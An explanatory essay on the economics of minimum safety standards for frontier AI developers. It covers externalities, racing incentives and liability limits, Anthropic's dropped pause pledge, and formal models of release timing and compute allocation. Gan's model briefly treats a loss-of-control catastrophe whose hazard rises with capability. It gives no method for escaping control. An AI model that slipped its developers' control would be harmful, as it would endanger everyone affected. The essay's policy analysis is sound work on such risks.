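# Minimum safety standards for AI developers and how racing companies respond to them

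## Why racing AI companies take too little care, and what a minimum standard changes

A minimum safety standard is a legal requirement that every company it covers take at least a stated amount of precaution. Building codes and aircraft certification work this way. Governments have begun to consider similar minimums for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most of what these companies do about risk today is voluntary. In the second International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025, which describes how a company plans to manage risk as its models improve. They found only a few jurisdictions making such practices legally required.

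The case for a minimum safety standard rests on the economic claim that a company following its own interest takes less care than would be best for everyone, and that racing against rivals widens the gap. A minimum may not close that gap, because a racing company can obey the rule and compete harder on whatever the rule does not cover.

### Efficient care

Suppose a developer could run an extra round of safety tests before releasing a model. The tests cost 2 units of money and lower the expected harm from the model (the probability of an accident times its size) by 10. The developer would bear 1 of that 10, through lost customers, lawsuits and a damaged reputation, and other people would bear the other 9. The tests would therefore cost the developer 2 and save it only 1, so it skips them. Society as a whole is worse off by 8, because spending 2 would have avoided 10 in expected harm.

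Economists call harm to outsiders an externality. Efficient care is the amount of precaution at which one more unit costs as much as the expected harm it prevents, counting harm to everyone. Some risk remains, because a precaution that costs 12 and prevents harm of 10 makes society poorer by 2. Let C(x) be the cost of taking care x and H(x) the expected harm that remains. Society does best where C′(x) = −H′(x). A company that bears only a share s of the harm takes less care, stopping where C′(x) = −sH′(x). If s is one tenth, the company buys only precautions that prevent at least 10 of harm for each 1 it spends. The tests in the example prevent 5 for each 1, so the developer would lose money on them even though society would gain.

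Markets partly close this gap. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) write in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, published while all three were at OpenAI, that for markets to do this, a company must know how risky its product is, and customers must also know and pay less for a riskier one. Customers of AI companies seldom know, because outsiders can hardly judge how a complex model will behave, much as passengers cannot inspect an aircraft's software. Even well-informed customers pay only for their own safety. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens over a possible brake fault, which endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the buyers.

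### The cost of arriving second

A race is a competition with a large extra reward for arriving before rivals. According to Askell and colleagues, the reward can come from patents and secrets, customers who find it hard to switch, and early access to scarce hardware, data and researchers. Safety work takes time, and in a race a company can lose more from the delay than it spends on the work.

If the tests in the earlier example delay the release enough to cut the developer's chance of winning a prize of 100 by five percentage points, they cost the developer 7, the original 2 plus an expected loss of 5. They still cost society about 2, because the rival gains the 5 that the developer loses. With a prize of 200, the developer's cost rises to 12, and even a company that expected to pay for the full harm of 10 would skip the tests.

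If both companies run the same tests for the same length of time, neither falls behind, so the prize no longer affects the calculation and the tests again cost each company 2. Askell and colleagues describe this as a collective action problem, in which companies may well prefer an industry where everyone takes more care, but each still loses by going first. A rule that binds all of them removes that penalty. It also has to compel them, because each company would spend 2 on tests to save only 1.

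How much of this applies to AI depends on how much a company gains by being first, which nobody has measured. Late entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and Askell and colleagues cite work which finds that these advantages often outweigh those of being first. Their analysis covers pessimistic scenarios in which speed brings at least a moderate reward. To examine the worst case, they also assume that companies care only about profit, though they don't believe this. Companies that compete indefinitely to stay ahead of each other, with no final winner, feel the same pressure when the distance between them is small.

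### Where liability runs out

The oldest remedy is to make the company pay afterwards for the harm it does. If the developer had to pay the full 10, it would run the tests without being told to, at least while the prize for speed stayed modest. Shavell (2005), an economist at Harvard Law School, explains that this works only if the injurer's assets cover the harm. An injurer with too little money, whom lawyers call "judgment-proof", takes too little care and takes up the dangerous activity too often. Shavell models individuals, though he expects many of his conclusions to hold for firms.

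Suppose the tests cut the chance of an accident from 3 percent to 2 percent, and an accident would do damage of 1,000. Expected harm falls by 10, as before. But a company with assets of 100 can never pay more than 100, so its expected payment falls only from 3 to 2. Testing saves it 1 and costs 2, so it skips the tests. A negligence rule, under which a company pays only if it failed to take proper care, gives a stronger incentive. Testing then reduces the company's expected payment from 3 to zero, which is worth the cost of 2. But the court must know what proper care would have been, and in a race, where the tests cost 7, a saving of 3 is still too small to make the company run them.

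The largest developers could pay very large damages. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a market value of around $1.3 trillion in late November 2026, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Ordinary accidents would not exhaust that, but a catastrophe could. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), its voluntary framework for the gravest risks, includes a category for AI that helps people build chemical or biological weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. No company could compensate the victims of such an attack, and its market value would fall as soon as the claims arrived.

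Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compares lawsuits with safety rules on four considerations: whether the company can pay for the harm it causes, whether the authority or the company knows more about the risk, whether victims will sue, and what each system costs to run. Safety rules can also fail, because a regulator who misjudges the risk will set the wrong level of care. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, finds that neither instrument alone produces the right amount of care and that using both generally does better. On that view, a minimum standard supplements liability. It applies before anyone is harmed, and to rich and poor companies alike.

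### What a minimum standard fixes, and what it leaves open

Several other instruments resemble a minimum standard but work differently. A tax puts a price on risk and lets the company choose how much care to take. If the developer in the example owed a tax equal to the expected harm to outsiders, the tests would save it 9 in tax as well as the 1 it already bears, so it would run them if it were not in a race. A disclosure duty requires the company to publish what it does and relies on customers, investors and voters to react. The first AI laws rely heavily on disclosure. A voluntary pledge may have the same wording as a legal minimum, but the company that made it can change it.

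Lawmakers can set minimum standards for inputs, procedures or outcomes. An input standard might require each developer to use a fifth of its computing power for safety research. An inspector can check that share from records, but a developer can meet it with research that reduces no risk. A procedural standard might require an audit before each release, but a company can still release a dangerous model after a well-run audit if it doesn't have to act on the findings. Anthropic already pays for a review of this type about once a year to check whether it followed its own policy. Under that policy, the reviewer looks at "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

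An outcome standard sets a measured level of risk that no model may exceed and lets the developer find the cheapest way to stay under it. This comes closest to what society wants, but it requires someone to measure the risk. Anthropic (2026) described its attempt to do this for biological weapons in the announcement of its new policy. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but those tests were too weak to establish that the risk was high. The company also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends. A regulator with an outcome standard would face the same difficulty, as well as opposition from the company's lawyers.

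Every one of these rules leaves the company some choices that affect risk or its competitive position, which we can call unregulated margins. For example, a developer that must give a fifth of its computing power to safety can buy more computing power in total, and one that must pass an audit can train its next model during the audit. In a race, speed is the most important unregulated margin.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

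Anthropic tried for more than two years to hold itself to a standard that no law imposed. It published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy tied safeguards to capabilities, so that a model that could seriously help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a weapon would need stricter protection against misuse and theft. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called this a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk at acceptable levels. But Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, point to a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent safeguards.

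Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 without the pledge. Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. It argues that the total risk depends on what all developers do, and that if one paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The company concedes that this has not happened yet but says that it looks likely enough to prepare for. The announcement also says that Anthropic found its capability thresholds far more ambiguous than expected, saw politics turn towards competitiveness and growth, and doubted that any company could meet the highest safeguards alone. It cites the research organisation RAND, which describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

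Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, writes in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), that Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable probability of reaching the next thresholds within two years. He thinks meeting the safeguards that people associated with those thresholds would have meant pausing development, or something close to it, potentially for years. He also describes a side effect relevant to designing outcome standards. Because a finding of high capability would have forced a pause, he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the capability, though he does not think the company made unreasonable calls.

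In place of the pledge, Anthropic now publishes non-binding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. It still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk. Anthropic would then delay until it matched them. In both situations, waiting gives no advantage to a careless competitor.

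A company has an interest in blaming its rivals for a change that also suits its business, so its own text is weak evidence of its motive. Karnofsky says the rewrite was first about design flaws and second about competition. He also denies that the race is a coordination problem, because some companies close behind the leaders would treat another's pause as an opportunity. If he is right, voluntary agreement won't work and the argument for a binding rule gets stronger; he writes that "We can't leave this up to the companies". Williams and Freund correct the more dramatic accounts of the change by noting that Anthropic lowered none of its existing safeguards. It did withdraw a promise of more expensive care in the future, which is what one would expect a race to affect first.

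Competition does not rule out all unilateral restraint. Scripps News reported that in November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed early training of its next one by six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of "costly delays" and called for mandatory testing by government agencies or third parties. Six weeks is much shorter than years, and Anthropic chose the length, but the episode still counts against any model in which a racing company never gives up time voluntarily.

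By then Anthropic had started to treat speed as a separate policy question. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports an October roadmap in which the company wrote that rules against deploying dangerous models may also need to address the pace of development. Predictions about minimum standards differ on how speed would respond. One is that requiring every developer to run the tests removes the penalty for going first, so care rises to the efficient level and society gains the 8. Another is that developers run the tests but compete harder on whatever the rule leaves free, especially speed. Society then gains nothing from the rule if the extra haste adds 8 or more to expected harm.

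## When a minimum standard brings care to the efficient level

The prediction that care rises to the efficient level once every developer has to run the tests rests on five premises:

1. The regulator can observe whether a developer takes the precaution.
2. The regulator knows roughly how much care is efficient.
3. The rule binds every developer in the race.
4. The expected penalty for cheating exceeds the gain from it.
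5. The rule leaves no other dangerous choice free.

If all five conditions hold, developers take exactly the care the law requires, which the regulator has set at the efficient level. They gain nothing by cheating, and in a race they would lose far more from extra tests than they would save.

### Observing the precaution

Inspection is expensive because a regulator normally has to check compliance whether or not anything has gone wrong, while a court applying a negligence rule looks at a company's conduct only after harm. If one release in fifty caused harm, a court would study one release for every fifty that a regulator had to inspect. Shavell (2012) uses a simple model to show that this makes negligence cheaper to enforce, and concludes that courts should examine conduct in more detail than regulators do.

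This cost matters less for frontier AI, where only about a dozen companies publish safety frameworks and waiting for a catastrophe before checking would defeat the purpose. Finding inspectors who can recognise unsafe work, and keeping them motivated, is harder. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a scheme in which governments license private firms to inspect AI developers. An inspector can pay for the tools and staff needed to detect unsafe work, or save the money and detect nothing.

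Suppose the government pays inspectors a bounty for each unsafe developer they catch. Developers facing a good inspector behave safely, so the inspector earns no bounties but still has to pay for its tools. It stops investing in them, and developers that notice go back to skipping safety. Bova and colleagues recommend paying inspectors unless they miss unsafe behaviour they should have found. To apply that exception, the government still needs its own experts who can discover what an inspector missed.

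### Knowing the efficient level

Shavell's comparison of lawsuits and safety rules depends partly on who knows more about the risk. For some hazards, the regulator knows enough. Everyone understands the danger of driving fast past a school, and a regulator can easily learn how to pasteurise milk. Frontier AI doesn't yet have a safety measure that regulators can learn so easily. Developers know their own models best, but even Anthropic could not tell from its tests whether its models posed a high biological risk.

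In Shavell's formal model, a regulator that knows less than the parties it regulates can't require the efficient level of care from each one. Each party spends x on care, which lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that would do harm h. Efficient spending minimizes x + p(x)h, so a party that could do more harm should spend more. The regulator knows how h varies among the parties but not the h of any particular party, so it has to set one standard for all. Its best standard is the care that would be efficient for a party whose potential harm is average.

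In Shavell's numerical example, the harm from an accident is equally likely to be any multiple of $1,000 from $10,000 to $100,000, and each extra dollar spent on care removes about a tenth of the remaining accident risk. Efficient spending ranges from about $69 for the least dangerous party to $92 for the most dangerous. The best single standard, $86.12, makes parties that would do less than $55,000 of harm spend too much and lets those that would do more spend too little. A regulator that can sort developers by how dangerous they are can improve on this by setting a separate standard for each group, which rules tied to a model's capabilities attempt to do.

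The best standard is lower when liability also works. If each party has assets of $80,000 and victims sue 90 percent of the time, it falls to $70, because the threat of lawsuits already persuades all but the least dangerous parties to spend more than that. With assets of $70,000 and a 65 percent chance of a lawsuit, it is $76. With assets of $60,000 and a 50 percent chance, liability is too weak to help, and the best standard returns to $86.12. Catastrophic AI risk resembles this last case, since no company could pay for the harm. Care then depends on the standard alone, so lawsuits won't make up for a regulator that sets it too low.

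A regulator can also know things that companies don't. Shavell extends the model to include a danger common to all parties that only the regulator can measure. In the $80,000 case, the best standard rises from $70 to $81 when this danger is worse than the parties assume, and falls to zero when it is absent, because the parties already take more than enough care. A government with secret intelligence about attempts to steal AI models would have this kind of advantage.

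### Binding everyone and punishing cheats

A developer not covered by the rule can skip the tests and overtake those that run them, so gaps in coverage bring back part of the disadvantage of being careful. For the rule to work, the developers it covers must also expect to lose by breaking it. In the earlier example with a prize of 100, running the tests costs a developer 7 and saves it 1, so cheating gains it 6. If the regulator catches one cheat in four, the penalty has to exceed 24. With a prize of 200, cheating gains 11 and the penalty has to exceed 44.

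A fine may be too small in the races where the prize is largest, and a company can't pay a fine larger than its assets. Regulators can avoid these problems by barring developers from selling a model until it meets the standard. A developer that fails then loses the income it was racing for.

### A quality standard that gates release

Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, a preliminary preprint that has not been peer reviewed, models a rule of this kind. Two firms start developing at the same time, and each chooses only when to release. Longer development improves a model's quality, with diminishing returns, and better models do less harm to society. The first firm to release gets a market share α, which is more than half, and the other gets the rest. Firms discount later income at a rate r, so a firm that releases at time t earns e^(−rt) times its model's value times its market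 share.

A firm without a rival would keep improving its model until the gain from another month of work no longer exceeded the cost of delaying income by a month. With a rival, waiting also risks coming second. Very early on, a firm would rather come second, because releasing a poor model first earns less than releasing a good one later. As models improve, releasing first becomes more attractive, until at some date the two options earn the same. After that date, each firm would want to release just before the other, so the first release happens on that date.

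Qi works through an example in which the first firm takes 70 percent of the market, the discount rate is 10 percent per period and quality approaches a maximum of 1. The race leads to a release at time 0.38, when quality is only 0.32. A firm without a rival would release at 2.40, and the best time for society is 2.64, when quality is 0.93. Delaying release from 0.38 to 2.64 reduces the harm from a model from 0.46 to 0.005. Qi chose the numbers for illustration and did not fit them to data.

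Suppose the law forbids release until quality reaches 0.93, so neither firm can release before time 2.64. By then, even a firm without a rival would already want to release. Neither firm gains by waiting longer, so both release on the date that is best for society. A tax equal to the harm delays the first release only from time 0.38 to 0.78, because firms still gain from releasing first.

The regulator needs to know how fast quality improves and how much harm poor models do, but not how large the reward for winning is. This makes the second premise easier to satisfy. Qi writes at one point that the best standard rises with the first firm's market share, but that share doesn't appear in Qi's formula for the best release date.

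A standard can also be too high. Quality never reaches 1, and each step closer takes longer and prevents less harm. A required quality of 0.99 would delay release until about time 4.6. Society's total, which is value to customers minus harm, discounted for delay, would fall from 0.705 to 0.62. A standard of 0.8 would give about the same total, 0.61, so in this example the regulator has considerable room for error in both directions.

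A much weaker standard can do harm, although Qi claims that any standard between the racing level and the best level helps. That claim assumes that, without a rule, both firms release at 0.38. But under Qi's payoffs, a firm that shares the market equally at that date earns 0.15, while one that waits until 2.40 and takes only 30 percent earns 0.21. So without a rule, one firm would release early and the other would follow much later with a good model, and society's total would be about 0.06.

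Suppose the regulator then sets a standard of 0.46. At that quality, a firm earns slightly more from half the market than from releasing second, so both firms release as soon as the law allows. Customers get two poor models instead of one poor model and one good one, and society's total drops to about −0.12. The result for a standard of 0.93 still holds after this correction, because at that standard a firm earns less by releasing later than by releasing at the same time as its rival.

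Qi's model also assumes that more development always makes an AI model safer. This is reasonable for faults that testing removes, but doubtful for models that become more dangerous as they become more capable, for example because they can help someone build a weapon. A standard for such models would have to measure safety separately from general quality, and regulators would have to define it precisely. Qi points to repeated delays in drafting the technical standards for the European Union's AI Act, and warns that a standard nobody can define may in practice act only as a delay.

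### Waiting periods

A regulator that can't measure quality might require developers to submit a finished model and then wait, without changing it, before releasing it. Qi argues that this makes the released models worse. Suppose rivals would release in month 12 without the rule, and the required wait is three months. According to Qi, they would submit their models in month 9 and still release them in month 12, with three months less development.

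This doesn't follow from the payoffs in Qi's model. Consider a firm deciding in month 9 whether to submit. Without the rule, it would wait until month 12 because it would rather come second with a better model than release first in month 9. The rule delays both outcomes by three months, which reduces both payoffs by the same factor, e^(−rΔ), where Δ is the length of the delay. The firm therefore still submits in month 12 and releases in month 15, with the same quality the model would have had without the rule. In the appendix, Qi cancels this factor and recovers the original condition, but then subtracts the three months anyway.

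Submitting in month 9 makes sense if the rule instead lets developers keep improving the model while they wait. The firm then submits in month 9, keeps working and releases a fully developed model in month 12, as it would have done without the rule. Qi expects this version of the rule to postpone release to month 15 and improve the model, but the payoffs give a firm no reason to wait that long. The reviewers would also have examined a model three months less developed than the one customers receive.

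| Case | Submission | Release | Development time in the released model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No waiting period | none | month 12 | 12 months |
| Developers must freeze the model, as Qi concludes | month 9 | month 12 | 9 months |
| Developers must freeze the model, from Qi's payoffs | month 12 | month 15 | 12 months |
| Developers may keep working during the wait | month 9 | month 12 | 12 months |

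Qi's outcome could still occur if something outside the race fixed the release date. A developer that had to deliver in month 12 to win a very large contract might well freeze its AI model in month 9 to leave time for the review. Even then, the AI model would be less safe only if repairing the faults found in review cut expected harm by less than the lost development would have. Suppose the three lost months would have cut expected harm by 4, and the repairs cut it by 6. The AI model would then be safer by 2. In Qi's model, reviewers never find a fault or reject an AI model, so the wait can't do any good. Qi allows that a review that screened out poor AI models might do more good than harm.

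Evidence from practice could settle some of these questions. Qi cites China, where generative AI services have had to pass a security assessment before deployment since August 2023, but does not measure whether the assessments made models better or worse. In theory, a waiting period that finds no faults leaves quality at the level the race produced, and a well-chosen quality standard does better.

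### Where competition selects unsafe conduct

In Qi's model, the race always causes the first release to come too early, so a well-set standard always helps. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) examine when a rule would help and when it would do harm. In their model, two developers race through many rounds of work towards a prize. A safe developer pays for precautions and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer skips them and moves at a higher speed s, but with probability p it suffers a disaster and loses everything it has earned.

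Han and colleagues model a population of 100 developers who meet in pairs and follow one of three strategies: always being safe, never being safe, or starting safe and then doing whatever their rival did in the previous round. Developers tend to copy whichever strategy earns more, and Han and colleagues calculate how common each strategy becomes in the long run.

When the finish is near, the prize matters far more than the income from each round. Let the prize be worth 100 for each round that a safe developer needs to win it. Two safe developers have equal chances and earn 50 each per round. Two unsafe ones finish s times as fast but keep their winnings only if they avoid disaster, so each earns 50 × s × (1 − p). Safety pays them better as a group when

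p > 1 − 1/s.

Competition depends on a different comparison, because a developer may meet either kind of rival. A safe developer earns 50 against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one, which gets to the prize first. An unsafe developer earns 100 × s × (1 − p) against a safe rival and half of that against an unsafe one. If both kinds of rival are equally common, safety earns more, and tends to spread, when

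p > 1 − 1/(3s).

If an unsafe developer is 1.5 times as fast as a safe one, the boundaries are 1 − 1/1.5 = 0.33 and 1 − 1/4.5 = 0.78. The table shows the payoffs for one disaster probability from each of the three regions, ignoring the small income from each round.

| Chance of disaster | Each of two safe developers | Unsafe developer against a safe one | Each of two unsafe developers | Developers earn most if both are | Competition favours |
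|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50 | 120 | 60 | unsafe | unsafe conduct |
| 0.6 | 50 | 60 | 30 | safe | unsafe conduct |
| 0.9 | 50 | 15 | 7.5 | safe | safe conduct |

A safety mandate helps when the risk of disaster is between 0.33 and 0.78, because developers would do better if all of them were safe, but competition pushes them towards unsafe conduct. At 0.6, a developer gains 10 by abandoning safety while its rival stays safe, so both abandon it and end up with 30 each instead of 50. Above 0.78, a mandate changes little because the risk alone keeps most developers safe. Below 0.33, it over-regulates by forcing developers that would have earned 60 each to settle for 50.

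"Society" in this model means only the racing developers, so the model leaves out harm to anyone else, which is the main reason for having a safety rule. At a disaster probability of 0.2, two unsafe developers together earn 20 more than two safe ones. If they also caused more than 20 in expected harm to outsiders, society as a whole would be better off with the mandate. Han and colleagues do examine disasters that also hurt the rival developer, and find that the boundaries stay the same when the finish is near.

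The upper boundary also depends on the assumption that a safe developer gets no prize when an unsafe rival finishes first and then suffers a disaster. If the safe developer collected the prize in that case, safe conduct would start to spread at a disaster probability of about 0.54 instead of 0.78, and the region where a mandate helps would shrink. Adding competitors raises the upper boundary, to 0.94 with five developers, because at least one is more likely to skip safety and win.

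Over-regulation is a larger concern when the finish is far away, because developers then earn most of their income from the individual rounds. In the paper's example, two developers share an income of 4 per round, and precautions cost each of them 1. Two safe developers earn 1 each per round. Two unsafe ones earn 2 each if they avoid disaster, so they do better on average when the chance of disaster is below 0.5. Without monitoring, however, the strategy of starting safe and copying the rival tends to spread once that chance exceeds 0.25. Between 0.25 and 0.5, developers are therefore more cautious than their own earnings justify, and Han and colleagues recommend encouraging risk-taking. Here too, harm to outsiders could reverse the conclusion.

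A regulator would have to decide without knowing which region it was in. Bova and colleagues connect this with the Collingridge dilemma, David Collingridge's observation that people can seldom predict a technology's effects until it is widespread and hard to control. They find that stronger deterrence often slows companies down when the risk is low. That loss of speed may be worth accepting when a disaster would mostly hurt outsiders, and they make a similar exception for large external harms.

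In Han and colleagues' main model, a developer caught skipping safety loses its income for that round. When the finish is near, this penalty does not move either boundary, because the income is tiny compared with the prize. Even losing the income from every later round makes no difference. Bova and colleagues let the regulator impose a stronger penalty, slowing a caught developer to below the speed of a safe one.

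Under Han and colleagues' payoffs, a regulator that could stop a caught developer completely would need to catch about 24 percent of unsafe developers to make safety spread at a disaster probability of 0.6, and about 41 percent at 0.4. These rates look achievable for an inspector who can recognise unsafe work, but they depend heavily on a penalty that takes away the prize.

Both models assume the fifth premise, that developers can't make any other dangerous choice. Qi's firms can't buy more computing power to reach the standard sooner, and Han and colleagues' safe developers all move at the same fixed speed, whereas real developers choose how fast to move.

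## Why companies can answer a safety minimum by moving faster

A developer can obey a safety rule completely and still take more risk somewhere else. An offsetting response is a change in behaviour that removes part of the safety a rule adds, and it happens because the rule makes risky conduct less dangerous. For example, a developer might do all the required safety research and then hurry its next model. This breaks no rule, so better inspection won't stop it, whereas a good inspector can catch a developer that evades the rule by recording ordinary research as safety research.

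In the earlier example, running the tests makes society better off by 8. If companies then moved faster and caused 3 of new harm, society would still be better off by 5.

### Cars, accidents and measured tasks

The idea became well known through a study of car safety. In the late 1960s, the United States began requiring seat belts and other safety devices in new cars. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20 percent higher without them. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation*, Peltzman (1975) compared actual deaths with the number expected from earlier trends and found no reduction. He attributed this to people driving less carefully in safer cars. Some of his data suggested that deaths fell among people in cars and rose among pedestrians.

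Later studies mostly found a weaker response. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and Offsetting Behavior*, found some signs of riskier driving, but concluded that the devices saved many more lives than the riskier driving took. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, found that the laws reduced deaths, with no significant sign that drivers took more risks. But drivers who hurry save only a few minutes and risk their own lives, while a racing developer might win a market and leave other people with most of the harm.

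*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) describes a related gap in accident law. Under a negligence rule, courts consider how carefully someone drove but not how many miles. Careful drivers pay nothing for the accidents they still cause, so they drive too much. Similarly, a rule about the care taken with each AI model doesn't limit how many models a developer trains, or how soon.

Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, show that rewarding people for the measurable part of a job draws effort away from the rest. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores spend more time on test preparation and less on encouraging curiosity or creative thinking. Likewise, if a rule counts only audited safety research, a developer might take its best safety staff off unaudited work.

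### When a racing developer slows down

Unlike these studies, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a preprint from November, models a race. In its model, three developers each have computing power that doubles every six months. Each divides it among serving customers, safety research, and capability research, which makes models more powerful. The race starts with an AI system that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. A developer that gives 50 percent of its computing power to capability research, 5 percent to safety and 45 percent to customers finishes in 18 months.

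At any time before the finish, the developers may lose control of an AI system, which would destroy the future earnings of all three. The hazard is the chance of this happening in a given month if it has not happened yet. It rises as models become more capable. Safety research lowers it by building up knowledge that protects every later model. In Gan's scenario, a year of safety research at the 5 percent share cuts the hazard of later models to 36 percent of what it would have been. The cumulative hazard H is the sum of the hazard over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). At full speed H is 1.39, so the probability is 75 percent.

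Slowing down lowers this total because developers know more about safety when they reach each level of capability, but it also raises the total because they spend longer exposed to the dangers of each level. Gan defines the value of a month, V, as the net fall in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay. At the 50 percent research share, V is 8.3 percent, so an extra month would lower H by 0.083 and the probability of catastrophe by about two percentage points. V is smaller for slower developers, because they have already removed more of the hazard.

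A developer in the race accepts another month of delay only if

V ≥ Nr + κ(N−1)π.

The number of developers, N, is 3. The monthly discount rate, r, is 0.25 percent, so income that arrives a month later is worth 0.25 percent less. The parameter κ measures how much the prize depends on arriving early. Each month of lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by e^κ. Gan sets κ at 0.075, so a one-year lead multiplies the odds by about 2.5. The prize's share of everything the industry stands to earn is π, which Gan assumes is one half.

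To see where the formula comes from, suppose one developer slows by a month and its rivals do not. It reduces only the hazard from its own research, which is a third of the industry's total, so cumulative hazard falls by V/3. Discounting reduces what the developer expects to earn by 0.25 percent. Its chance of winning the prize also falls by one twentieth, from 33.3 percent to about 31.7 percent. Since the prize makes up half of what it expects to earn, this reduces its expected earnings by another 2.5 percent. The developer therefore slows only if V/3 is at least 2.75 percent, so V must be at least 8.25 percent. The formula gives the same result: 3 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25, which Gan rounds to 8.3.

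If all three developers slowed by a month together, nobody's chance of winning would change and the hazard would fall by the full amount V. Their only loss would come from discounting, so they would accept a month's delay if it were worth at least 0.25 percent. A developer acting alone would require 33 times as much. If a binding rule limited how fast every developer could advance, the three would earn most by putting only 0.06 percent of computing power into capability research. They would take 69 months to finish, with a 6 percent probability of catastrophe.

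### How a safety minimum speeds up research

Suppose the law now requires every developer to put 25 percent of its computing power into safety research. Safety knowledge then grows about 1.6 times as fast as before, and every later model is less dangerous. But that also leaves less hazard for a month of delay to remove. At the old speed, V falls below 8.3 percent, so going that slowly is no longer worthwhile for the developers.

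The rule has not changed the number of rivals, the discount rate or the prize, so the developers still require 8.3 percent before they slow down. They move computing power from customers to capability research until V reaches 8.3 percent again or they have none left to move. Gan reports the research shares below and the risks in the last two columns. Solving the model's equations gives the time to the finish and the risk if research had stayed at 50 percent.

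| Required safety share | Research share | Left for customers | Months to finish | Risk if research stayed at 50% | Risk when developers race | Risk under a common rule on speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 45% | 18.0 | 75% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 31.1% | 17.1 | 65% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 0% | 15.8 | 46% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

The minimum still lowers the risk a great deal. A required safety share of 25 percent cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 53.6 percent, even though the developers race harder. The probability would have fallen to 46 percent if they had kept to their old speed, so racing harder offsets about a quarter of the improvement. Peltzman found that drivers offset all of the improvement in car safety. Raising the research share from 50 to 75 percent also brings the developers' finish forward by only about two months, because extra computing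 power adds less and less to research speed.

Gan finds a similar response in a separate test, which keeps the safety share at 5 percent and makes safety research more productive. If safety research were a quarter more productive and developers kept the same speed, the risk would fall to 63 percent. Instead, developers raise the share of computing power they put into capability research to 61 percent, and the risk falls only to 66 percent. Across the higher productivity levels Gan tries, racing cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the reduction in risk. Less productive safety research can also speed up the race. At three quarters of the baseline productivity, a month of waiting provides so little protection that developers put 95 percent of their computing power into capability research, and the risk reaches 89 percent.

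Much of the difference between 53.6 percent and 4.1 percent comes from years of waiting, so it overstates the common rule's advantage over the minimum. At the original 5 percent safety share, development takes more than four years longer under the best common rule than in the race. A country that fears a foreign rival may not be able to wait more than a year. Gan also works out the best common rule that delays the finish by no more than 12 months. Under that rule, developers put 7.7 percent of their computing power into capability research and the risk is 47 percent, only a little lower than under a 25 percent safety minimum with no limit on speed.

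### How much depends on the assumptions

Nobody has measured the 8.3 percent. Gan assumes that racing developers give half of their computing power to capability research, and chooses the value of κ that makes them do so. We can therefore use the model to work out how developers who race that hard would respond to a rule, but not whether developers are racing.

The 18 months, the three companies and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan uses them as a scenario and notes that surveys of AI researchers report much lower median risks, of 5 to 10 percent. With a full-speed risk of 25 percent, a developer racing at the same speed requires only 1.7 percent from a month of delay, and a common rule would reduce the risk to 3.8 percent. Below a risk of about 12 percent, no value of κ can explain a 50 percent research share,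 because waiting removes so little hazard that developers would race faster than this even without a prize for speed. Gan tests the higher safety shares only in the 75 percent scenario, so the size of the offsetting response at lower risks is an open question.

In Gan's model, each developer also has to choose one research share and keep it until the finish. At full speed, three quarters of the hazard comes in the last three of the 18 months. A real developer could move fast early and slow down when its models became dangerous, or speed up on seeing a rival close behind. Either would change how a safety minimum works.

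The offsetting response in Gan's model depends most on the assumption that developers earn nothing from customers during the race. They therefore lose nothing by taking computing power away from customers, and with a 25 percent safety minimum, they stop serving customers altogether. A real company that did this would lose the income that pays for its research.

Suppose instead that the developers always kept 45 percent of their computing power for customers. The extra 20 points for safety would then come from capability research, whose share would fall from 50 to 30 percent. The same equations give a finish after 21 months and a risk of about 36 percent. In this case the safety minimum would slow the race instead of speeding it up, and the risk would be lower than the 46 percent that the minimum would achieve at an unchanged speed.

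Real developers probably fall in between. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites the 2026 accounts of one frontier developer, which show that at least 73 percent of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers. Such a company clearly gives research a high priority. But it spends at most 27 percent on serving customers, so it could hardly find another 20 percentage points for safety without losing most of its sales or slowing its research.

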